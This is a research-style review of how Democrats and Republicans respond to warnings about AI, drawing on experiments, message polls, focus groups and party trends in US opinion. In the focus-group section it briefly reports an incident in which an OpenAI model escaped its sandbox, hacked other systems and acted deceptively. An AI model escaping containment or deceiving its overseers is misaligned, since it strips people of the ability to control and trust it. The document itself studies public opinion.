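However, a warning about one of AI's harms can also change how people see others. Brodeur and colleagues' message about electricity made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, and in one of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made people see AI as more capable of immediate harm. In focus groups in the summer of 2026, Engagious found that a message that began with jobs and ended with catastrophe appealed to both conservatives and liberals. A campaign that starts with jobs might reach people who find extinction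 far-fetched, but it could also make the whole message sound more Democratic.

That risk has probably grown since the experiments described here, all of which were finished before 2026. Menon and Zhang ran theirs while Joe Biden was president, as did Battiston and colleagues, who found that the leaders and election programmes of both American parties rarely mentioned AI. In March 2026, *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticised a Blue Rose Research survey for testing which messages about AI would most increase support for Democrats. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, cites a press release in which Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the building of AI data centres.

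*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* argues that whether politicians can use AI for partisan gain will depend on who the public thinks will win and lose from it. If voters come to see workers as the losers and Trump's allies in the technology industry as the winners, a speech attacking "tech tycoons" may no longer seem neutral to Republicans. Repeating the 2024 experiment with the same speeches would show whether this has happened, but only with a much larger sample. Researchers would need about 22,000 Americans, split between the pessimistic speech and the comparison group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between the parties in that speech's effect.

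## Argument ratings, message polls and focus groups on AI

Pollsters usually test messages about AI by showing everyone the same arguments and asking how convincing each one is, or which is best. Some publish results by party, which are missing from most of the AI experiments. But a rating is weaker evidence of persuasion than a treatment effect.

### What a rating measures

Someone who calls a warning about AI convincing may have changed her mind, may have already agreed, or may have no strong view and be answering politely.

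Democrats and Republicans can rate a warning equally convincing even if it changes minds in only one party. Suppose 80% of each party call a warning convincing. All of those Democrats already wanted AI regulated, but only 60% of Republicans did, and the warning won over another 20%. It therefore raised support by 20 points among Republicans and not at all among Democrats. Biased evaluation can also lower the ratings of arguments that still persuade people a little. In the AI Impacts poll, people rated an argument about AI and music as one of the more compelling reasons to fear AI.

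Similar ratings from Democrats and Republicans show that neither party finds an argument ridiculous or insulting, which makes backlash less likely. An experiment in which a message shifted both parties' views equally would be much stronger evidence that they respond alike, because its comparison group shows what people would have thought without the message.

### The Maryland consultation

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults by the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, has the most detailed ratings by party. Participants first read a briefing on AI's benefits and dangers. For most of the proposals, they then rated arguments on both sides, scored the proposal's acceptability from 0 to 10, and said whether they favoured it. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the material beforehand, according to the program's press release,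 *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

One proposal would require AI programs to pass a test before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan. The table shows how many people found each argument very or somewhat convincing.

| Argument | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| **For testing** | | |
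| Government should act before AI causes harm | 86% | 83% |
| Companies chasing profit cut corners on safety | 84% | 86% |
| AI errors have already ruined people's lives | 84% | 86% |
| Companies use AI to exploit their customers | 83% | 85% |
| AI programs are often biased against some groups | 79% | 77% |
| **Against testing** | | |
| Government should wait for clear evidence of a problem | 57% | 65% |
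| The private sector can deal with risks faster | 60% | 69% |
| Existing laws already cover the harm | 60% | 66% |
| The market will solve the problem | 54% | 66% |
| Officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69% | 73% |
| **Final decision: in favour of testing** | 81% | 84% |

The arguments for testing convinced an average of 83% in both parties. The arguments against it convinced 68% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats, yet Republicans were no less likely to favour testing in the end. (The margin of error on a difference between the parties is roughly 5 or 6 points, so some of the individual differences could be chance.)

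People also often rated opposing arguments as convincing. Among Republicans, 83% found the argument that the government should act before AI causes harm convincing, and 65% said the same of the argument that it should wait for clear evidence of a problem, so at least 48% found both convincing. Independents found the arguments on both sides less convincing than Democrats or Republicans did, and only 63% of them favoured testing. They had also heard less about AI.

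An earlier survey by the same group, the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives another reason not to rely on ratings. It presented registered voters with the same ten arguments in February 2024. Republican support for testing was 76% then and 8 points higher in 2025. The arguments for testing convinced the same share of Republicans in both years, but the arguments against it convinced more of them in 2025 (68%, up from 59%). If ratings determined decisions, Republican support should have fallen. The two samples came from different populations and survey panels, which may explain part of the change.

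Everyone in the consultation read the arguments before deciding, so it can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's decision. Comparing the results with ordinary polls can't settle this either, because the questions differ. In April 2025, 83% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans told Quinnipiac University that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, according to Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page that summarises the 2024 survey alongside ordinary polls. The gap was 26 points in that poll and almost zero in the consultation, but this may be because Quinnipiac's question invited people to judge a government led by Trump, while the consultation's question about testing did not. To find out what the arguments did, the researchers would need to let a random half of the sample decide without reading them.

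The Program for Public Consultation says it uses surveys to help find common ground between opposing parties, so it hopes to find agreement between Democrats and Republicans. Anyone can check how it reached its results by reading its full questionnaires.

### The argument that AI could go rogue

The 2025 briefing mentioned that some experts fear uncontrollable AI, but participants didn't rate an argument about it. The 2024 survey included a related warning, that powerful programs "could even go rogue" and try to eliminate humans, in an argument for an international treaty on large-scale AI. Among the roughly two-thirds of the 3,610 participants who read the argument, 87% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans found it convincing.

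The parties were much further apart on the treaty itself, which 84% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans favoured. At least 12% of Republicans must have found the argument convincing but still opposed the treaty. One reason may be the opposing argument, that a global agency would violate national sovereignty, which convinced 62% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats.

Even the 87% and 84% don't measure how convincing people found the catastrophe argument alone, because the same paragraph also warned of hackers attacking power grids and deepfakes disrupting other countries' politics. Someone who thought the part about rogue AI was silly could still have called the paragraph convincing because of the hackers.

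### Five quotations without names

Anonymous quotations let researchers test what a person said without the party cue that the speaker's name might provide. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) had voters read anonymous quotations, in random order, from Pope Leo XIV, the Republican senator Josh Hawley, Sam Altman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and David Sacks, an AI investor who was advising the White House.

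| Speaker | Main claim | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Hawley | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| Sacks | The US should cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Andreessen | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

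Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are sceptical of racing ahead with AI. They may be right, but the quotations differ in more than their attitude to AI. Hardly anyone opposes moral discernment, whereas agreeing with Andreessen means accepting both that AI is at least as important as electricity and that we owe it to our children to develop it. Many respondents took no side, including 44% on each of the Altman and Sacks quotations.

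The results for the quotations aren't broken down by party, and none of the five speakers was warning of an AI catastrophe. The test also can't show how voters would react to the speakers' names. Hawley's attack on a "rich and powerful elite" might appeal to many Democrats until they learn who made it. Showing the names to a random half of the sample would have tested this.

The same survey included an experiment in which each voter was randomly assigned a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions on AI. Voters said whether the position would make them more or less likely to support that candidate. Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Democrats opposed candidates who would stop states from regulating AI, while Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about them. The experiment is better evidence about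 the parties than the quotations, but it concerns candidates' policies and relies on people to predict how their own votes would change.

Toscano and Stone wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which had already campaigned against blocking state AI laws. They say they worded the questions as neutrally as possible. The institute then used the results to lobby Republicans in particular. Its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* calls the rapid development of AI "a political loser for Republicans".

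### How wording changes the party gap

In June 2026, a polling organisation asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of AI in eight different ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78% (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the figures by party.

| What voters supported or preferred | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
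| Formal safety review, as for new drugs, over light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | +12 |
| Focusing on safety review over helping companies move quickly | 74% | 62% | +12 |
| Required review over voluntary review | 70% | 62% | +8 |
| Government-led standards over company-led standards | 67% | 61% | +6 |
| Required safeguards over no regulation | 82% | 77% | +5 |
| A bill in Congress requiring safety tests | 72% | 72% | 0 |
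| A formal review process that White House officials are considering | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| Tests that the federal government is already running with AI companies | 56% | 65% | −9 |

The gap runs from 12 points in one direction to 9 in the other. Each gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the extremes probably exaggerate the true range. Still, the pattern has a plausible explanation. In the last two rows, voters were judging something the Trump administration was doing or considering, which could work as a party cue. The last question also emphasised national security, and Republicans supported other security measures in the poll, such as export controls, more than Democrats did.

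These comparisons don't isolate the effect of wording, because a law requiring safety tests is a different policy from voluntary cooperation with companies. The institute says it ran some wordings as split-sample experiments, in which random groups of respondents see different versions. But its published questionnaire doesn't mark any. If the same people answered all eight questions, the earlier questions could have influenced their answers to the later ones.

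The alternative offered can affect support even more than the wording does. When the only alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, but only 26% and 18% did when the alternative was required safeguards. Support for banning local data centres fell from 63% to 44% among Democrats and from 49% to 29% among Republicans when voters could choose regulated data centres instead. These falls of 19 and 20 points are similar, but they could occur without anyone changing their mind about AI.

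Voters were also asked whether they agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should address it, and 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans did. The statement combines a factual claim with a call for action, and voters saw no counterargument, so these percentages probably overstate how many believe the factual claim.

The institute aims to inform policymakers, who are more likely to act on a poll if both parties seem to agree. It calls partisan differences "negligible" and says the widest gap in the survey is 11 points, on export controls, but its figures include a 17-point gap on whether to ban more powerful AI or leave it unregulated.

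### Extinction against jobs and children

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the message in each set that would do most to make them take action, such as signing a petition, and the one that would do least.

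Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Their main finding about voters is that the theme of weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Perhaps Trump voters take a catastrophe more seriously when the danger comes from hostile people using AI than when it comes from AI itself, but this is only a guess because each theme had just three messages.

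Since people had to compare messages, one had to come last. If the messages about jobs made people 6 points more willing to sign a petition and those about extinction made them 2 points more willing, extinction would rank much lower even though it had helped. The ranking also depends on a handful of sentences. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Different sentences about extinction might also have done better.

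The test is useful to a campaign that can use only one message. It doesn't contradict the experiments in which warnings of extinction raised concern about AI, because those experiments compared a warning with no warning.

The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues don't dismiss the danger of extinction, but they argue that campaigners should start with harms people already worry about. They hope the resulting laws will also reduce catastrophic risks. They present the test as confirmation of that strategy, so they had a stake in warnings about extinction testing badly.

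### Warnings from company heads, and a real incident

Focus groups can suggest why a message fails. In July and August 2026, Engagious held two rounds of groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women to find a message that would build support for AI safety rules. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. Engagious did not name a client or give the number of participants in its summary.

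In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei do. All three run AI companies (Amodei heads Anthropic). Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

Before the second round, details emerged of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious presented an account of the incident in place of the three company heads. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals now found a future catastrophe more plausible.

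A difference in trust would explain this well. A conservative who thinks company heads talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful would expect such warnings whether or not the danger was real, so they shouldn't change his mind. A liberal who thinks company heads are admitting something against their own interests would take the warnings more seriously. The escape of a model is evidence for both, because neither has to trust a company head to see why it matters. This explanation would also fit the source experiments, in which a message persuaded people less when they were suspicious of its source.

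But several other explanations fit equally well:

- The incident may simply be better evidence than anyone's opinion, in which case it would have persuaded people more even if they had trusted the company heads completely.
- Conservatives may have started out more sceptical. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were worried about this by September 2026. Biased evaluation alone could then have made the warnings seem weaker to conservatives.
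- Engagious changed other parts of the script too. The new version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising.
- The two rounds took place weeks apart, so other news about AI could have made people more receptive.

Nobody randomly assigned participants to one script or the other, so there is no way to separate these explanations. The groups were probably also too small to measure a change reliably. If each round included 20 conservatives, and the share who found catastrophe plausible rose from 40% to 60%, the margin of error on that 20-point increase would be about 30 points. The true margin could be larger, because this calculation assumes people answered independently, and in a discussion one confident speaker can sway a whole group.

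Despite conservatives' doubts about catastrophe, participants in the first round supported all six proposed safety measures whether or not they feared one. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of particular rules, such as requiring companies to be able to switch AI off in a crisis. Some conservative men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, where voters read a similar objection about China, 49% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats supported shared safety standards with other countries.

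An experiment could test the trust explanation by giving everyone the same account of the incident and randomly attributing it to an AI company head, an independent investigator or no one in particular. If trust is the problem, naming the company head should weaken the account's effect more among conservatives than among liberals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between those two reductions on a 100-point scale of concern, researchers would need about 3,100 people for each pair of versions compared. This assumes a standard deviation of 25 and equal numbers of conservatives and liberals.

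## Party opinion on AI over time

Experiments and message tests measure opinion only once. To find out whether Democrats and Republicans have moved together or apart over the years, we need polls that ask both parties the same question more than once. Wording affects the party gap so much that comparing a 2023 question with a different one from 2026 would be close to useless. Few pollsters have repeated a question about AI and published the answers by party.

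### Concern about AI in daily life

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, give results by party up to June 2025. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.)

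| More concerned than excited | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | about 44% |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |

(The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate from the other two, assuming the parties are about the same size.)

Between 2021 and 2023, concern about AI rose by about 15 points in both parties. ChatGPT came out in that period, and Democrats and Republicans presumably heard much the same news about it. Parallel persuasion would look roughly like this in national polls.

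Over the next two years, concern fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats. These opposite shifts left the parties level in 2025 and hardly changed the national figure. Someone who saw only the 2025 poll might take it as a sign of growing agreement. The shifts aren't evidence of backlash, because nobody knows what people in each party had read or heard in the meantime.

Age can't fully explain the split either. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that between 2023 and 2025 concern rose among adults under 30 and fell among those over 50. Republicans are older on average, but even if every Republican were over 50 and every Democrat under 50, these trends would lower concern by only about 6 points among Republicans and raise it by about 2 among Democrats.

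In June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited. McClain and Park break that figure down by age but not by party. If Republican concern has kept falling since 2025, Democratic concern must have risen by at least as much to keep the total steady.

Other surveys suggest that the parties still agreed about the danger in late 2025. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults that October how risky AI would be for society, and 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two answers out of five. (Their text also gives a gap of about 10 points on whether AI will benefit society, but their table shows almost none, so the text probably contains a copying error.)

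In September 2026, YouGov found a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether the risks of AI are "very serious". The parties may have moved apart suddenly, since AI was in the news far more by then, but the gap could also reflect a change in the question from the earlier one. Repeating either question would settle whether opinion changed.

### Trust in government and in companies

Pew also asked in 2024 and again in February 2026 how confident people are that the government will regulate AI effectively and that companies will develop it responsibly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares the two sets of answers.

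| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |

The gap on government swung by 29 points, the largest change in any of these series. But Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, so people were judging two different administrations.

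The change in president explains less of the shift in each party's trust in companies, since the leading companies were mostly the same in both years. The share of all adults with little or no confidence in the companies was 59% in both years, because Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts in opposite directions.

Perhaps people now associate AI companies with Trump. The Axios Harris Poll 100, which rates the reputations of well-known companies, provides some support for this. The Washington Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X had also become relatively more popular with Republicans.

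Anthropic, which entered the poll in 2026, had a party gap of only 1 point. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. If the gap for OpenAI came from opinions about AI in general, Anthropic should have a similar gap, since it sells much the same product. But this is one poll result for one company, and the head of the Harris Poll instead attributes the shift to the companies' "innovation and market dominance".

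The same poll found that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. These reports of change may mostly reflect which side people are on now, as with the students in the 1979 death penalty study.

Even if Republicans trust AI companies more than Democrats do, they may not take a company head's warning more seriously. In The Washington Times' figures, trust goes with a good opinion of the company, and someone who thinks a company will handle AI responsibly has less reason to fear its products. Company heads didn't persuade the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups.

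### Losing work to AI

In *The Politics of AI* (2026), Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis followed American workers through the Gallup Workforce Panel. They found that, until the end of 2025, how likely workers thought they were to lose their jobs to AI did not detectably differ by party. By the first quarter of 2026, a gap of 4.2 percentage points had appeared. Democrats were probably the more worried party, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found in February and March that 37% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

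Democrats and Republicans do different kinds of work, which could explain the gap in expected job loss even if party plays no role. Bloom and Makridis found that such differences explain a similar gap in AI use. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work, but the difference became statistically insignificant after they controlled for education, and reversed when they also compared people in the same occupations and industries. The gap in expected job loss didn't disappear in this way, so Democrats and Republicans with similar jobs may have begun to differ in how much job loss they expect. However, a 4-point gap in one quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

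Beliefs about who will gain and lose from AI already follow party lines, according to a study by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes their survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, including whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used a statistical method to group people by their pattern of answers and found four types of belief, ranging from strong support to a sense of serious threat.

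People who felt threatened preferred policies to delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some automated systems. Optimists preferred policies to help workers adapt, such as retraining. So even if a warning made people in both parties equally afraid for their jobs, they might still want different policies.

Dolan suggests that voters will tend to adopt their leaders' views on AI. A single survey can't show this, because people who already distrusted big business may have applied that distrust to AI without prompting from politicians. It also can't show whether views on AI are becoming more aligned with party.

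### Slowing down and losing to China

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a September 2026 *Politico* poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead.

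In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Fewer Republicans (30%) than Democrats (43%) thought China was ahead, so a belief that the country is losing doesn't seem to explain why more Republicans consider leading important. The parties differ more in how much they value leading than in whether they think China is ahead.

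A warning about losing control of AI could therefore frighten both parties equally and still win less support from Republicans for a slowdown. Neither poll repeats an earlier question, so the two polls can't show whether the parties' disagreement about competing with China is new.

### How AI bills become partisan

State legislators have had to choose between specific AI proposals for longer than most voters have. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

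In the survey, 76% of Democratic and 70% of Republican legislators considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and 65% of all legislators thought it was better to start regulating immediately than to wait. The parties disagreed about how to regulate, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Most other Republicans preferred looser oversight.

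Only about 2% of the invited legislators took part, including roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With samples this small, the margin of error on a difference between the parties is about 18 points, so the survey could have missed a sizeable disagreement about risk. The 29-point difference on formal regulation is large enough to be convincing.

In Idaho, racial bias was the point of conflict over a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software might be biased, and some opponents denied that there was a problem. The Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software worked. The legislature dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept one to open it to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

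In Illinois, a 2019 law required companies to tell job applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. It passed with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required some employers who used AI in hiring to report applicants' race, and a bloc of Republicans voted against it.

Colorado's law on insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote in 2021, after insurers testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A year later, a law restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes even though it was stricter in some ways. Six academics had testified in favour of it, and none had testified about insurance.

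Jacobson and colleagues conclude that an AI bill is more likely to divide the parties when it touches an issue they already fight over, uses a stronger form of regulation, or has supporters whom one party distrusts. They add that cooperation has become harder since 2022, as lobbying has become more organised and legislators have turned to tougher measures. All four of their cases became law, so the study leaves out bills that failed because of partisan conflict.

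By this account, a warning that AI could escape human control should appeal more easily to both parties because it describes a new problem. That advantage may disappear when someone proposes a remedy. Idaho dealt with this by choosing a weaker remedy, which may not satisfy people who fear a catastrophe.

### How equal responses can produce a growing gap

Opinion in the two parties can diverge over time even if persuasion is parallel, because Democrats and Republicans may hear different things. Suppose that average concern about AI starts at 50 on a 100-point scale in both parties, and that every warning raises it by 2 points in anyone who sees it. If Democrats see six warnings and Republicans see one, Democrats end at 62 and Republicans at 52, a 10-point gap even though everyone reasons in the same way.

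The same gap could also appear if everyone saw six warnings. Republicans might respond to all of them as Democrats do, but then become 10 points less concerned when they learn that their party's leader thinks the danger is exaggerated. Or they might engage in motivated reasoning and discount the warnings so heavily that each one raises their concern by only a third of a point.

| Explanation | What happens to Democrats | What happens to Republicans | Final gap |
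|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal exposure | Six warnings at 2 points each: 62 | One warning at 2 points: 52 | 10 |
| Party cue | Six warnings at 2 points each: 62 | Six warnings at 2 points each, then a cue worth −10: 52 | 10 |
| Motivated reasoning | Six warnings at 2 points each: 62 | Six warnings at a third of a point each: 52 | 10 |

A pollster who measured concern at the beginning and the end would get identical results in all three cases.

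Exposure seems to differ between the parties, but by much less than in this example. Pew Research Center (2026) reports in the detailed tables from its February 2026 survey that 53% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had heard or read a lot about AI. If everyone who had heard or read a lot saw six warnings and everyone else saw one, Democrats would have seen 0.4 more warnings on average than Republicans, which would open a gap of 0.8 points.

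What people hear about AI probably affects their opinion of it more than how much they hear. Those who had heard a lot about AI were no more likely to expect it to harm society than those who had heard a little (39% and 41%), and they were more likely to expect it to do good. This suggests that much of the news about AI doesn't warn of harm.

Unequal exposure can explain why Republican concern fell after 2023 only if the parties saw different messages, because seeing fewer warnings would just make concern rise more slowly. If each warning raises concern by 2 points and each reassuring message lowers it by 2, Republicans would have had to see four or five more reassuring messages than warnings between 2023 and 2025, and Democrats two or three more warnings than reassuring messages. That isn't hard to imagine, but nobody seems to have counted the messages each party saw.

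In the example, persuasion is also permanent. If it faded as fast as it did in Coppock's experiments, the 10-point gap would shrink to between 3 and 5 points within ten days, unless Democrats and Republicans kept hearing different things.

Party cues can explain the timing better. Trust in government and companies reversed or split between 2024 and 2026, after Trump returned to office with a policy of rapid AI development. Hearing that policy from him gives Republicans who like him a reason to worry less, and Democrats a reason to worry more. But conservative media may also have covered AI more favourably in the same period, which would be unequal exposure. Republicans may also have become more eager to dismiss warnings that reflected badly on their president, which would be motivated reasoning. All three could easily have happened together.

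### Data that would separate the explanations

The best test for motivated reasoning would be to repeat one experiment every year, showing the same warning to random samples of both parties and checking whether its effect among Republicans shrank as the party gap grew. If it did, motivated reasoning would be more plausible, although falling trust in whoever wrote the warning could have the same result. If the warning kept changing opinion equally in both parties, unequal exposure or cues would better explain the growing gap.

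This would be expensive. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, researchers would need about 9,800 people each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point change in the difference between the effects on Democrats and Republicans. Asking participants about AI beforehand could reduce that to about 3,500, if their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8.

To tell unequal exposure from cues, researchers would need a record of what people saw, such as logs of the news pages that volunteers visit. If exposure explains the gap, Republicans and Democrats who started with similar views and then saw the same mix of messages should have changed their views by similar amounts. If cues explain it, opinion should shift soon after a leader takes a position, mainly among people who heard about it. In September 2026, heads of AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump rejected the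 idea. Asking the same people the same question just before and after he rejected it would have been a good test.

Some of the movement may also come from people changing party. If a few Republicans who were worried about AI became Democrats, Republican concern would fall and Democratic concern could rise without anyone changing their mind about AI. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it could check this by grouping the members who answered in both 2023 and 2025 by their 2023 party and comparing their answers.

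### The comparison with climate change

People who worry that AI will become partisan usually have climate change in mind. In a 2008 analysis of Gallup polls, the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright showed that in the late 1990s, roughly half of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun. About a decade later, when the scientific evidence was stronger, around three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans.

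Cues from party leaders probably contributed, including cues from the opposing party. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared news coverage with trends in opinion and concluded that Republican doubts about climate change followed messages from Democratic politicians more than messages from Republican ones. On this account, Republicans learned from Democrats' warnings that climate change was a Democratic issue. The experiment on solar geoengineering fits this pattern, since a messenger from the other party lowered support.

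This suggests that a campaign about AI risk could lose Republicans even if Trump never mentioned AI again. If nearly all the politicians who warn about AI on the news are Democrats, Republicans may conclude that the warning isn't meant for them. A few Republican exceptions may not prevent this. As late as 2008, Newt Gingrich, a Republican former Speaker of the House, appeared with Nancy Pelosi in a television advertisement calling for action on climate change.

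On both issues, most people have to rely on experts to judge the danger. The usual remedy is regulation that would be costly for a large industry, and opponents can argue that China will carry on regardless.

But neither party owns AI as an issue the way Democrats own the environment. In a July report on the midterm elections, Pew Research Center (2026) found Democrats 14 points ahead on environmental policy, while 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI. Results differ in polls that make respondents choose between the parties. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a *New York Times*/Siena poll on 15 September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead.

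Trump may also have less influence on opinion about AI than Republican leaders had on opinion about climate change. According to Ortutay and Sanders, 67% of adults disapprove of how he is handling AI. Still, many Republicans are undecided about his handling of it and may yet follow his lead.

Another difference is that the heads of several AI companies have asked for a slowdown in AI, whereas oil companies didn't ask for one in oil production. Republicans were also the more worried party until about 2023. A Republican who becomes alarmed about AI now would be returning to an opinion that most of the party held three years ago, which should be easier than adopting one that has always been associated with the other party.

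The parties can diverge faster on AI, however. The gap on climate change grew by roughly 3 points a year over that decade. The parties went from level to 12 points apart on whether AI companies will act responsibly in about two years, or about 6 points a year.
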